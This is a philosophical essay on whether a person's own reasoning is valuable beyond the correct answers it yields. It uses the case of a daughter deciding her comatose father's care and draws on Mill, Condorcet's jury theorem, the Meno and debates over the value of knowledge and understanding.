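# Whether human reasoning has value beyond the correct answers it produces

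## The question and how to test it

People reason to find out what is true and what to do, and most of the value of reasoning comes from the answers they reach. Whether it has any other value is a question for ethics and for epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Enlightenment thinkers urged people to have the courage to use their own reason, and many philosophers still treat independent thinking as a main aim of education. But Matheson (2022) points out in *Why Think for Yourself?* that for nearly any question a person can ask, somebody else is better placed to answer it. Someone who cares about the truth should apparently just ask that person. Matheson nonetheless finds something defective in a life spent deferring to others on almost every question, even out of love of truth. It becomes harder to explain what the defect could be as the available answers improve.

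### A daughter and a source that is always right

Suppose Ruth's father has had a major stroke. He is in a coma, cannot breathe without a ventilator and left no written instructions. His doctors think it would be defensible either to keep him on the ventilator long-term, with a small chance of partial recovery, or to withdraw it and keep him comfortable. Ruth has to choose. She can work it through herself by questioning the doctors, talking to her father's friends and remembering what he used to say about illness and dependence. Or she can ask a source that she knows is always right and follow its answer. Does she lose anything if she follows the answer?

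Real relatives face this choice without such help. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, surrogates (the people who decide for a patient who no longer can) often mispredict what the patient would want, and many find the task very stressful. Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma what he wants, so they measure surrogates' accuracy with hypothetical scenarios. They ask a patient what treatment he would choose, separately ask the surrogate to predict the answer, and compare the two. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. More than nine in ten of the scenarios were about treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

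Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, defend a tool that would estimate what a particular patient would have chosen, using a language model further trained on the patient's own digital traces. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that where those traces hold real evidence of the patient's wishes, people can read it directly and with more context. Where they hold none, the model produces a plausible guess that rests at best on what similar people prefer. This is a serious objection to the proposed tool, but it has little force against Ruth's source, which is stipulated to make no mistakes.

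"Right" could mean two things in this stipulation. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* distinguishes substituted judgment, which aims at what the patient would have chosen, from the best-interests standard, which aims at his overall well-being. The two can conflict, as when a man would have refused a machine that could have given him several good years. The guarantee should cover only what should happen to Ruth's father, by whichever standard is correct. If the source were also infallible about whether Ruth ought to consult it, its answer would settle the question without helping anyone think about it.

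### Means, ends and parts

A thing has instrumental value when it is good because of what it brings about, and non-instrumental value when it is good for its own sake. If Ruth's deliberation has only instrumental value, it is like the drive to the hospital, and nothing of value is lost when a shorter route leads to the same place.

Reasoning could also be a constitutive part of a good, as notes are part of a melody, which is easy to confuse with being a means to it. G. E. Moore gave a way to tell parts from means in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). A good thing that existed without its means would keep all its value, but without one of its parts it would no longer be the same good. The ventilator is a means to the father's breathing, so nothing valuable would be lost if he breathed without it. But seeing a parent through a last illness might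 be a good that includes thinking hard about what the parent would have wanted. If so, the source can secure the right treatment and still leave Ruth without that good.

Moore added that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and that a part may be worth nothing by itself. His example was the awareness of a beautiful object. The object unseen has little or no value, and awareness as such often has little, but together they have a great deal. Reasoning could be like this. Deliberation that ends in error might be worthless, while a correct answer that Ruth has worked out might be worth more than the same answer and the same effort counted separately. Moore's favoured test for what is good was to imagine the thing existing in complete isolation. That test is risky for reasoning because it leaves out the two facts that may matter most, that the reasoning is about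 her father and that it leads to the correct answer.

Most writers call the value in dispute "intrinsic", but people often conflate two distinctions when they use that word. Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996; first published 1983) separates them. The first is between final goods, which people value for their own sake, and instrumental goods, which they value as means. The second is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it gets from something else. A thing can therefore be a final good without being an intrinsic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) includes the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be good for its own sake, but only because of its history, which relates it to something outside itself.

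Not everyone accepts Korsgaard's route to this conclusion. She held that a thing's goodness is extrinsic if it comes from people's interest in the thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, reply with a comparison to chess. Legal moves exist because of human conventions, but the position on the board makes a given move legal. Similarly, human concern might give a thing its value while that value still depends on the thing's own features. They instead reach Korsgaard's conclusion through cases like Lincoln's pen, though some philosophers still resist that conclusion.

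The dispute matters for Ruth because any non-instrumental worth in her reasoning probably depends on its relations to other things, such as the fact that the decision concerns her father, that it is hers to make, and that her conclusion is sound. Korsgaard would call that worth extrinsic. So a proof that reasoning has no intrinsic value, strictly speaking, would not show that it is a mere tool. Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) adds a case that even Korsgaard's contrast between ends and means does not cover. A man values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, not for its own sake or for its effects. Ruth could similarly care about deciding carefully because of its connection to her father. "Non-instrumental" is the safer word for most of these cases, though the use of "intrinsic" is too old to disappear.

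### Holding the answers equal

The equal-answers comparison separates the value of reasoning from the worth of the answer by keeping the answer fixed. A person gets the same correct answer in two cases, once through her own reasoning and once from outside. In the first case, Ruth deliberates for a week and chooses comfort care for her father. In the second, she asks the source on the seventh day, it gives comfort care as the answer, and she agrees. Her father receives the same treatment at the same hour in both cases, so if the first is better in any respect, the answer cannot be the reason.

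Matheson describes a small real-life version in which Dana, a logic student, believes on her professor's word that De Morgan's rule is valid (the rule lets one infer, for instance, "either not A or not B" from "not both A and B"). One night she thinks it over and sees why it holds. Her belief is the same as before, and on Matheson's account it was already true, justified and even knowledge. He concludes that she has gained understanding, a grasp of why something is so.

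Doubts about the answer can easily spoil the comparison, because nobody has ever met an infallible source and people imagine an ordinary gadget instead. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Relying on it seems wrong to him, and he doesn't think the risk of error explains why. He gives the example of someone who has lost their moral convictions through amnesia and learns that they once believed abortion to be wrong. Simply readopting the belief seems problematic, even though they have no particular reason to think their earlier self was dishonest or incompetent. He also imagines a future brain scanner that could show what an expert really thinks, which would rule out lying. Adopting the expert's belief still seems wrong to him.

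These are one philosopher's reactions, and a reader who is content with the scanner has no reason to share his conclusion. But they do show how to check for the mistake, by removing one ground for distrust at a time and seeing whether the unease goes with it. In Ruth's case, the answer must be correct, and she must also have at least as much reason to trust it as she would have to trust her own conclusion. Otherwise, the difference between the cases could be that she has less reason to trust the answer.

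The later benefits of practice can also spoil the comparison. A week of hard thought may leave Ruth better prepared for her mother's illness. Matheson argues that even failed attempts to think a question through can teach people how a debate is laid out, lead them to the answer to another question, or make them humbler about their abilities. Having the evidence also helps a person adjust when it changes. In his example, Bill believes on trust that butter is healthier than margarine, so when he hears that a set of studies was flawed, he cannot tell whether his belief depended on them. Matheson also regards good intellectual character as valuable in its own right, but much of the value of these gains is instrumental, because they lead to more correct answers later.

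The cleaner way to set aside the value of these skills is to suppose that Ruth ends up with the same skills in both cases, however she got them, and to look only at this decision. Letting her keep the infallible source for life would also make the skills unnecessary, but it would change the question from one decision to a whole life of asking, in which her abilities might decline.

Even if a loss remained after all these precautions, it would not follow that Ruth should refuse the source's help. Deference here means adopting a belief or decision because a trusted source gives it, without judging the reasons oneself. Howell allows that people may often be right to defer on moral matters when the alternative is a serious risk of acting wrongly. He claims only that reaching the same knowledge without deferring would have been better, other things being equal. For Ruth they may be far from equal,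 because the week of deliberation could be the worst of her life.

### What Ruth could lose, and to which source

"The value of reasoning" can refer to at least four things. The first is Ruth's capacity to weigh considerations and draw conclusions, which she has even when she is asleep. The second is her use of that capacity, the weighing she actually does that week. The third is the understanding she gains from it. She grasps why comfort care is right for this man well enough to explain it to her brother and to see what would follow if the prognosis changed. The fourth is her standing to decide, which means that the decision is hers to make. Standing is not a mental achievement, since she would have it even if she decided by tossing a coin.

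People can exercise their reason while relying on others. *Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, by Matheson and Lougheed, collects rival definitions of epistemic autonomy, or thinking a question through for oneself. Elizabeth Fricker describes a supposedly ideal thinker who takes nobody's word for anything, but adds that a human who tried to live that way would be paranoid, cognitively lacking or deeply irrational. Sandy Goldberg sets a lower standard, on which a person judges for herself when she has the relevant reasons, appreciates their significance and could explain how they bear on her judgment. By that standard, Ruth can get all her facts from the nurses and still think for herself.

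Standing is complicated because Ruth holds it on her father's behalf. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that most patients want their loved ones to make these decisions. Its subtitle, "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used", sums up the surrogates' own attitude to predictive software. So her father may have cared who decided as well as what happened to him. If he did, Ruth's loss of standing could be a loss to him too.

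What Ruth gives up also depends on what the source does. Suppose first that it only names a treatment. She then neither weighs the question nor understands the answer. She keeps her capacity and her standing, since she can still refuse. She also does a little reasoning, because she has to judge whether the source deserves her trust.

In another version of the case, the source explains its answer. It reminds Ruth of a remark her father made after his own brother's stroke, sets out the prognosis and shows how the two are connected. If she follows the explanation and now holds her belief for those reasons, she is no longer deferring by Howell's definition. She has also had to think to follow it. Matheson quotes Linda Zagzebski's view that a teacher cannot give a student understanding and can at most recreate the conditions in which the student acquires it. Ruth has missed only the experience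 of finding the answer herself. People who locate the value of reasoning in understanding should say that she loses nothing by using this source, while those who locate it in the work of discovery should say that she loses almost as much as she did with the source that gave no reasons.

A source that decides and acts is a different case. John Stuart Mill imagined such a source for a whole country, a good despot who manages everybody's affairs well. Suppose Ruth arrives at the hospital one morning to find that the source has already had the ventilator withdrawn. She had spent the week deliberating and had settled on the same course the night before. Her ability to reason is intact, she has used it, and she understands exactly why this was right. Her father is receiving the care he should receive, but she did not make the decision. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with that has to treat her standing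 to decide as only a safeguard against bad decisions, which has no point once the decisions are sure to be good.

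## Reasoning as a way to find and correct errors

People often discover by reasoning that they were wrong, and the best-known defence of free inquiry starts from how often they are wrong. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill denied that a government or the public has any right to silence an opinion, even one that only one person holds. He argued that nobody can be sure the opinion is false, and that silencing it would be an evil even if they could be sure, partly because a truth that nobody challenges becomes "dead dogma". An infallible source would mainly undermine the first argument, which depends entirely on the chance of error.

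### The argument from fallibility

The argument has six steps:

1. An opinion that an authority wants to silence may be true.
2. An authority that silences it decides the question for everybody else without letting them hear the other side, and so assumes its own infallibility.
3. No person, government or age is infallible.
4. Human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their errors.
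5. They correct them by experience and discussion together, since facts seldom make their own meaning plain.
6. So an authority that silences discussion destroys the grounds for trusting anyone's judgment on the question, including its own.

Mill's evidence for the third step is historical. He thought the Athenian court that condemned Socrates for impiety and corrupting the young had honestly found him guilty. He also remarked that people take their certainties from their surroundings, so a man who is an Anglican in London would have been a Buddhist or a Confucian had he grown up in Peking.

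In the second step, Mill used "assuming infallibility" to mean deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the contrary case. He did not object to feeling certain. A censor can assume infallibility even when defending a true belief, and Mill condemned doing so even in defense of his own most solemn convictions.

The fourth step matters most for the value of reasoning. Mill thought that on any question that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging, and the hundredth is only comparatively capable. If human opinion is still fairly rational on the whole, raw judgment cannot explain it. Mill attributed it to people's ability to correct their mistakes, which requires discussion as well as experience. Ruth may remember her father saying that he never wanted to live on a machine, and her brother may remember that he said it as a joke, after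 a bad film. Until they talk, neither of them knows how seriously to take the remark.

Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should levy no taxes and fight no wars, because they have to act on their best judgment even though it is fallible. Mill considered the objection that they may therefore also ban a doctrine when they are convinced it is false and dangerous. He replied that banning a doctrine requires assuming much more than levying a tax does. A government may presume that an opinion is true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, but that does not justify assuming its truth in order to prevent its refutation. Critics of a tax can be left free to attack it and may get it repealed, whereas a ban on criticism also silences the people who could have told the government that the ban was a mistake.

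The charge of assuming infallibility is a good answer to a censor, but it does not apply to people who merely consult a source of answers, because a source need not silence anybody. Ruth's brother can go on arguing with her source for as long as he likes. Mill's claim about correction still applies, though. People who get ready-made answers may stop raising objections, and their errors could then last just as long as they would under a censor.

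### What free discussion is for

In chapter II of *On Liberty*, Mill defends discussion because of what it brings about. *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II* (Macleod, 2021) calls his argument teleological, because it starts from an end he values, knowledge of the truth, and shows which conditions enable people to reach it. Mill does not appeal in the chapter to an abstract right to air one's opinions. *The Arguments of On Liberty* (Turner) notes that his main defence of discussion there does not rely on the book's liberty principle, which allows society to coerce rational adults only when they risk harming others. *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* (Blasi, 2024) also reads the chapter's arguments as epistemic, and traces them to Mill's belief that societies flourish or stagnate according to the quality of their public opinion, and above all according to whether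 its errors can be corrected.

Scholars disagree about whether Mill would have let other goods outweigh free discussion. Macleod compares discussion to medicine and architecture, practices with ends of their own that can conflict with other ends, and thinks Mill would have settled such conflicts by asking what best serves human happiness. Jacobson, in *A Defense of Mill's Argument for the "Practical Inseparability" of the Liberties*, reads Mill as an absolutist who allowed nobody to censor an opinion for being false, immoral or even harmful. But Jacobson also rests the right to express such opinions on utility, as one of the moral rules whose acceptance does most for human flourishing in the long run, so Mill's defence of free discussion is instrumental on both readings.

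Macleod notices an ambiguity in Mill that matters for Ruth. Mill sometimes writes as if free discussion were necessary for knowledge, and sometimes as if it were only conducive to it. If it is only conducive, a better method could replace it, much as satellite navigation has replaced asking strangers the way, but no method could replace it if it is necessary. However, Mill had a demanding idea of knowledge, in which knowing something includes being able to connect it to its grounds and answer objections. No source can simply give someone that ability. If the only concern is whether Ruth's belief is correct, the argument that discussion is necessary has to rest on human fallibility, and her source is infallible.

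### Stephen's doubt about discussion

The Victorian lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), agreed with Mill that liberty should be judged by its results but thought Mill had misjudged them. Stuart Warner, in *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), explains that Stephen valued liberty as a means to society's well-being and wanted to weigh its advantages and disadvantages in particular cases. One of the objections Warner lists is that freedom of thought does not tend towards truth, contrary to what Mill had suggested.

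Mill's low opinion of the public gives this objection some support. If ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a question, the hundredth would probably learn little from hearing them, and they may keep him from being heard.

But Mill knew, as Macleod says, that false beliefs can prevail through long periods of free discussion. He claimed only that fallible people have no other way of finding their errors. Leaving hard questions to experts does not avoid the problem, because experts are fallible too. Jacobson points out that people tend to adopt their peers' views and to be more sensitive to evidence that confirms what they already believe. He argues that expert testimony is subject to the same hazards, so its reliability depends on institutions that tolerate dissent. Deciding case by case whether to suppress a doctrine has a similar weakness. Anyone who wants to suppress a doctrine because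 it does more harm than good needs to be right about the harm, and Mill had already observed that an opinion's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth.

This is enough to answer Stephen's case against tolerating dissent. But it does not give most people a reason to work out their own answers, since a society can tolerate dissenters while nearly everyone defers to others.

### One hundred and one judges

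In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén argues that some people have a reason to think for themselves even when someone else is at least as likely to be right, because doing so benefits others. Laypeople cannot assess most scientific questions, so they rely on agreement among experts, which is better evidence when the experts have reached it independently.

Dellsén's example is the 97% agreement among climate scientists that human activity has helped cause recent warming. Suppose a few powerful scientists had proposed this and thousands of others had accepted it on their word. The others would have accepted it even if the first group had been wrong, so their agreement would give a layperson no more reason to believe it than the first group's announcement did. But Dellsén says most climate scientists evaluate the idea for themselves, often using different kinds of evidence,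 so it would be nearly impossible for so many of them to make the same mistake.

Some philosophers, drawing on Mill, defend independent thinking differently. They argue that independent thinkers disagree more, and that their disagreements drive them to gather more evidence. Dellsén doubts both claims. If two independent thinkers disagree and each has half of a community copying them, the community is as divided as it could be, yet hardly anyone in it thinks independently. Disagreement can also waste effort. In late nineteenth-century Germany, the followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering quarrelled over how human vision works and ignored the compromises that outsiders proposed. The dispute faded only in the 1920s, as Hering's keenest followers reached the end of their careers. Dellsén admits that one episode does not prove that disagreement generally holds back the search for truth.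 His own argument doesn't depend on disagreement, and it is strongest when the independent thinkers all agree.

The French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that illustrates how much independence can help. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer and every judge has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right, whatever the other judges say. Then a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller one, and with enough judges it is almost certain to be right.

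If 101 judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right almost 98% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least 51 judges are. The probability of this is the sum of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) for every k from 51 to 101, where C(101, k) is the number of ways of choosing k judges out of 101. The total is 0.9791.

| How the 101 people answer | Chance that the majority is right | Expected mistakes in 1,000 questions |
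|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently and is right 60% of the time | 97.9% | 21 |
| All copy one of their own number | 60% | 400 |
| All copy a source that is right 95% of the time | 95% | 50 |
| All copy a source that is right 99.9% of the time | 99.9% | 1 |

The gap between the top two rows illustrates Dellsén's point. Real groups usually fall in between. If the 101 people form five camps of about twenty, and each camp copies its own leader, the majority is right only 68% of the time, because the group has only five independent judges. The theorem also supports Stephen's doubt. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so more independent thinking makes the majority less accurate when each thinker is right less than half the time.

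The value of independence also depends on how accurate a source people would otherwise copy. The 101 judges make fewer than half as many mistakes as a source that is right 95% of the time, but about twenty times as many as one that is right 99.9% of the time. The group would need 235 independent members to match the more accurate source. Dellsén wants experts to think for themselves so that laypeople can trust the result. That reason weakens as the source improves, and if the source is accurate enough, laypeople would do better if the experts copied it.

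The group could also vote first, then consult the source and weigh its answer alongside the votes. If the judges and the source do not tend to make the same mistakes, a source that is right 99.9% of the time should count for about as much as a lead of seventeen votes. So if the judges split 60 to 41 against it, a lead of nineteen, the source is probably wrong. Combining the evidence would reduce the error rate from one in a thousand to roughly one in two thousand. Independent reasoning can therefore improve on a very good source, but not on one that cannot err, because no vote against such a source is a reason to doubt it.

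### Who checks the source

A defender of Mill will reply that people have to find out how often a source is right before they know it is reliable, and that this takes people who can tell right answers from wrong ones without asking it. Mill said that people who defend a doctrine as useful instead of true only shift the assumption of infallibility from one point to another. Anyone who treats a source's reliability as beyond question does the same, because the belief that the source never errs is also an opinion that can be wrong. Mill wrote that the beliefs with the best warrant have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded", and he thought this was true even of Newton's physics.

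If this is right, a community in which nobody could reason independently would have no good grounds for trusting the source of its answers, however good that source was. Reasoning would then keep some instrumental value no matter how reliable the answers became, though this leaves open how many people would have to do it.

To be 95% confident that a source errs less than once in a thousand answers, a checker needs to check 2,995 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. A source that erred once in a thousand would have only a 5% chance of making no mistakes in that many answers. At ten answers a day, the checking would take about ten months. Showing with the same confidence that the source errs less than 5% of the time takes 59 randomly chosen answers with no mistakes.

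A single infallible checker would be enough. Suppose instead that the 101 judges use majority vote to check a source that is right 99.9% of the time. They will disagree with it on about 22 of every thousand questions, and they will be wrong in about 21 of those cases. Nine independent experts who are each right 90% of the time could match the source's accuracy. Checkers can improve on a bare vote by going back to the disputed answers and hearing the reasons on each side, since people can often follow a proof that they would never have found. This is the kind of discussion Mill had in mind.

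Some answers are much harder to check than others. Checkers can test a source's weather forecast by waiting to see what happens, but waiting won't show whether comfort care was right for Ruth's father. They would have to judge the reasons, and competent people might go on disagreeing about them. For questions like hers, checking might never justify anything close to 99.9% confidence, which limits any actual adviser. But Ruth's case stipulates that she knows her source is right, so whatever checking this knowledge requires has already happened.

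The checkers also have to be independent of the source. If they learned everything they know from it, they would approve its mistakes along with its correct answers, like scientists who accept a theory on their colleagues' word. So a community has to keep training people to reason without the source, and whether people who use such sources every day keep that skill is an empirical question. The checking also has to continue, because a source that did well on last year's questions may do badly on new ones. This work could occupy many people in every field, but nearly everyone would still have no part in it.

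Dellsén similarly asks people to think for themselves only on matters where others consult them as experts, and his argument presupposes that at least some laypeople defer. Mill wanted a standing invitation to the whole world to challenge our beliefs, but he did not require everyone to accept it. If nobody does, he wrote, we are still far from certainty, but we have done the best that human reason currently allows. His argument supports everyone's freedom to question the source, as well as the questioning that some people actually do.

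Ruth, however, has only the checkers' word that the source is reliable. If she had to check their work herself, she would need to answer every question they had answered, which would leave little point in having checkers. She can reasonably apply Jacobson's point about experts and ask only whether the checkers work separately and whether a checker who found a mistake could publish it without losing their job. She would have to reason about institutions to find this out, but she could do so without thinking about her father's treatment.

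Ruth's own deliberation would not help anyone check the source, because no later event will reveal whether she or the source was right. So if reasoning is worth doing only because it catches mistakes, she may as well ask the source on the first day and spend the rest of the week sitting with her father.

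## Understanding why an answer is correct

In the second half of his chapter on discussion, Mill stops arguing from human fallibility. He supposes that the accepted opinion is true and argues that people who never hear it contested still hold it badly. Ruth is in a similar position once she has asked her source, because her answer is certainly right and the only doubt is about how she holds it.

### What Mill thought people lose

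Mill thought that without discussion people first lose the grounds of a belief, then its meaning, and finally its hold on their conduct.

A person who no longer knows the grounds for a true belief holds it firmly but could not defend it against even the most superficial objection. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill warned that such beliefs tend to give way to the first plausible argument against them. But even if the belief lasted, he wrote, it would be only "one superstition the more", and a rational being ought not to hold the truth in that way. This fits poorly with the instrumental defence of free discussion in the rest of the chapter, because he seems to want something from a belief beyond its being true and lasting.

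Mill's example of a belief losing its meaning and influence is the Christianity of his own day. Believers accepted the maxims of the New Testament, such as that the poor are blessed and that they should not worry about tomorrow, as laws from an infallible source. Yet Mill guessed that not one in a thousand judged his own conduct by these laws. They followed the customs of their class or country, and looked to their neighbours to learn how far to go in obeying Christ. The early Christians, who had to defend their creed against enemies, had felt what it meant and lived by it.

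The example fits Ruth's case well, since these believers thought their answers came from a source that could not err. But it is weak evidence that discussion makes the difference. The early Christians had mostly chosen a despised religion, while most Victorians had inherited a respectable one, so the early Christians would probably have been keener whatever arguments they had heard. Mill also conceded that people cannot fully understand some truths until they have experienced them. People repeat a proverb all their lives and learn what it means only when they suffer a misfortune they could have avoided by heeding it. He claimed only that they would have understood more of it, and sooner, if they had heard people who understood it argue for and against it.

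Ruth's case involves no loss of influence on conduct, because she acts on her source's answer the same day. The loss of meaning is harder to dismiss. She may be able to say that comfort care is right for her father with little idea of what about him makes it right. But that is mostly a loss of grounds rather than of meaning.

### One side of the case

Students of geometry can learn why a theorem is true from its proof, without hearing anyone dispute it. Mill accepted this for mathematics, where he thought all the argument is on one side, but he held that on other subjects the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons. Even in the natural sciences, he thought, there is always a rival explanation of the same facts. For example, chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, rather than by oxygen. In Mill's view, someone who can't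 show why the rival explanation is wrong doesn't understand the grounds of her own opinion. In morals, politics and the business of life, he reckoned, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in dispelling whatever makes a different opinion look right.

Ruth's question is of this last sort. If her brother wants to keep their father on the ventilator, understanding why comfort care is right includes seeing why a small chance of partial recovery is not enough for their father. Mill thought people have to hear an argument from those who believe it and argue for it as hard as they can, so he would not have let Ruth learn her brother's case from a summary by someone who rejected it.

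An opponent could reply that ordinary people don't need to understand why their beliefs are correct, because they can trust trained experts to answer objections for them. Mill answered that experts can't deal with objections that nobody is allowed to voice, or tell whether their replies are satisfactory unless the objectors can respond. He noted that the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to refute them, but seldom gave the laity permission. Mill's answer is a good defence of free discussion, but it doesn't show that everybody should understand their beliefs. He granted the opponent's view of ordinary people for the sake of argument and showed only that somebody must know both sides, which a small class of disputants could do.

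Mill thought a truth could survive universal acceptance. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improved, and said that human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that people no longer contested. He considered the loss of live opponents a real drawback, but not enough to outweigh the benefit of general agreement. He wanted teachers to find a substitute that would press the difficulties of a question on students as hard as an opponent eager to convert them. Socrates' questioning had done this by showing people who repeated common opinions that they did not understand them. The disputations of medieval schools did the same less well, because they took their premises from authority.

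In this late passage, Mill softens his demand for opponents who believe what they argue. He ends up requiring that a person go through the mental process of a live controversy, whether other people force it on her or she does it alone. A source that knew the right answer could take her through it by arguing the wrong side well. But Mill doesn't explain why she should want to go through it if she already has the truth and will not lose it.

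### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates describes two men who could guide others to the city of Larissa. One knows the way, and the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about the road. Meno agrees that the second man is just as good a guide, then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than right opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless they were tied down. True opinions do nothing but good while they stay, but they don't stay long until a person ties them down "with causal reasoning", in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation. The translation in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for students of ancient philosophy, has "an account of the reason why".

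The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a practical advantage of knowledge over true opinion. If the road to Larissa at first seems to lead the wrong way, a traveller with only a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the road will keep going. On this reading, the tether is valuable because it keeps a true belief in place. Ruth has another tether, since she knows her source is right and can ask it again whenever she wavers.

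Zagzebski made the problem harder in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, which challenges reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, but a good espresso tastes no better because a reliable machine made it. Similarly, a reliable way of forming beliefs is good because true beliefs are good, but a true belief seems to gain nothing from the reliability of its source. So if reliability is all that separates knowledge from true belief, knowledge is no better than true belief. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the truth swamps the value of how the belief was formed.

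The same argument applies to reasoning. If reasoning is good because it tends to lead to the truth, then a true belief is no better for coming from reasoning. Zagzebski adds that finding some separate value in the source would not help, because a beautiful machine doesn't make better coffee either.

Her own solution is to stop thinking of a belief as a product. She suggests that knowing is related to the knower as an act is to the person who does it, and a good motive can make an act better. Intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness and care rest on a love of truth, and someone who reaches the truth through them gets credit for reaching it. Others think she gave up the product model too quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Berit Brogaard's objection that a valuable cause can confer value on its effect, as Lincoln's pen may get its value from its history.

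Either reply could explain why knowledge is better than a lucky guess, but neither clearly favours Ruth's own reasoning over asking her source. If she asks the source because she cares about getting the truth, her motive is excellent, but the credit for the answer may belong to the source. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, also in the encyclopedia, a visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower and gets correct directions. Most people would say that the visitor now knows the way, but that the success is due mainly to the passer-by. Ruth is in the same position as the visitor when her source only names a treatment.

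### If truth is all that matters

Veritism is the view that true belief is the only thing of basic value in inquiry. Alvin Goldman holds both veritism and reliabilism. In *Veritism and epistemic value*, Pritchard argues that the swamping problem threatens not only reliabilists but anyone who explains the extra value of knowledge by its usefulness for getting true beliefs.

Goldman and Erik Olsson answered that knowledge is more valuable than mere true belief because it makes further true beliefs, from the same reliable process, more likely. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues explain this view in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*. Suppose two travellers to Larissa both choose the right road at a fork, one by tossing a coin and the other by using a map that is right nine times in ten. At the next fork, the first has a 50% chance of choosing correctly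 if he tosses the coin again, and the second has a 90% chance if he still has the map.

Goldman and Olsson say that their solution depends on four empirical assumptions. It would need some, because in the example the second traveller gains nothing if there are no more forks or if he loses the map. Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that this makes the value of knowledge depend on how things happen to go later, and not on what knowledge is. Even if the solution succeeds, it has the awkward consequence that Ruth's deferential knowledge is at least as valuable as anything she could work out, because asking the source is the process most likely to give her more true beliefs.

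Veritists can still find something missing when the source only names a treatment. Ruth then has one true belief, while a daughter who understands why the treatment is right has many, about her father's values, his prognosis and how the two bear on the choice. Veritists would say that this daughter just has more true beliefs, and that a source that explained its answer could give Ruth all of them.

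### Understanding in place of knowledge

Kvanvig and Pritchard both conclude that philosophers should prize understanding rather than knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kvanvig thinks that knowledge is no more valuable than some states that fall short of it, such as a justified true belief that is correct partly by luck. Understanding is more valuable, in his view, and it requires a person to grasp how her beliefs fit together. Pritchard argues from the value of achievement. An achievement is a success due to a person's ability, as when an archer hits the target through skill and not because two gusts of wind cancelled each other out. Many philosophers think achievements are valuable for their own sake. The example of the visitor to Chicago shows that a person can know something without much achievement of her own. Greco (2021), in *The value of knowledge*, reports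 Pritchard's conclusion that only understanding is a genuine intellectual achievement.

Critics deny that understanding and knowledge differ so sharply. Brogaard says that Kvanvig compares understanding a whole subject with knowing a single fact, and that knowing a whole subject would also require seeing how its parts cohere. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that it is. Ruth needn't settle this, because even if understanding is a kind of knowledge, a person can know that an answer is right without understanding why.

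The coffee argument, which relies on two cups of coffee being the same, also doesn't apply to understanding. Ruth's belief that comfort care is right may be no better as a belief when she understands why it is right. But she then has understanding as well as the belief, and that understanding could be valuable even if it doesn't improve the belief.

### Answers at the back of the book

Matheson compares experts to a mathematics textbook with answers at the back. A student who just believes those answers will have true beliefs. If she tries the problems first, she may also come to understand the answers and learn how to do mathematics. When her result differs from the printed one, she should assume that the mistake is hers. Thinking for herself therefore doesn't make her less accurate, because she still accepts the printed answer. Matheson objects only to *mere* deference, which is accepting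 an expert's answer without also thinking the question through.

He also claims that a student can gain understanding only in this way. That is easy to accept when the student has only a list of answers, but less obvious when the student has a book that also explains them.

Suppose a student has to find the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 and so on. The back of her textbook gives the answer, 10,000. A better textbook adds that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n², and that 100² is 10,000. She can take this rule on trust too, without seeing why it is true. A third textbook shows why by representing the numbers as dots. One dot is a one-by-one square. Three more dots, placed along two adjacent sides and around the corner between them, make a two-by-two square, and five more make a three-by-three square. Enlarging a square with n dots on each side takes n dots along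 one side, n along an adjacent side and one for the corner. That is 2n + 1, the next odd number, so adding each odd number in turn makes the next square.

Partway through the third explanation, most readers understand why the result is true and no longer have to trust the book. They can then work out that the first thirty odd numbers add up to 900, and that adding the even numbers in order makes rectangles one dot longer than they are wide. They didn't discover any of this themselves, but that doesn't seem to make their understanding any worse.

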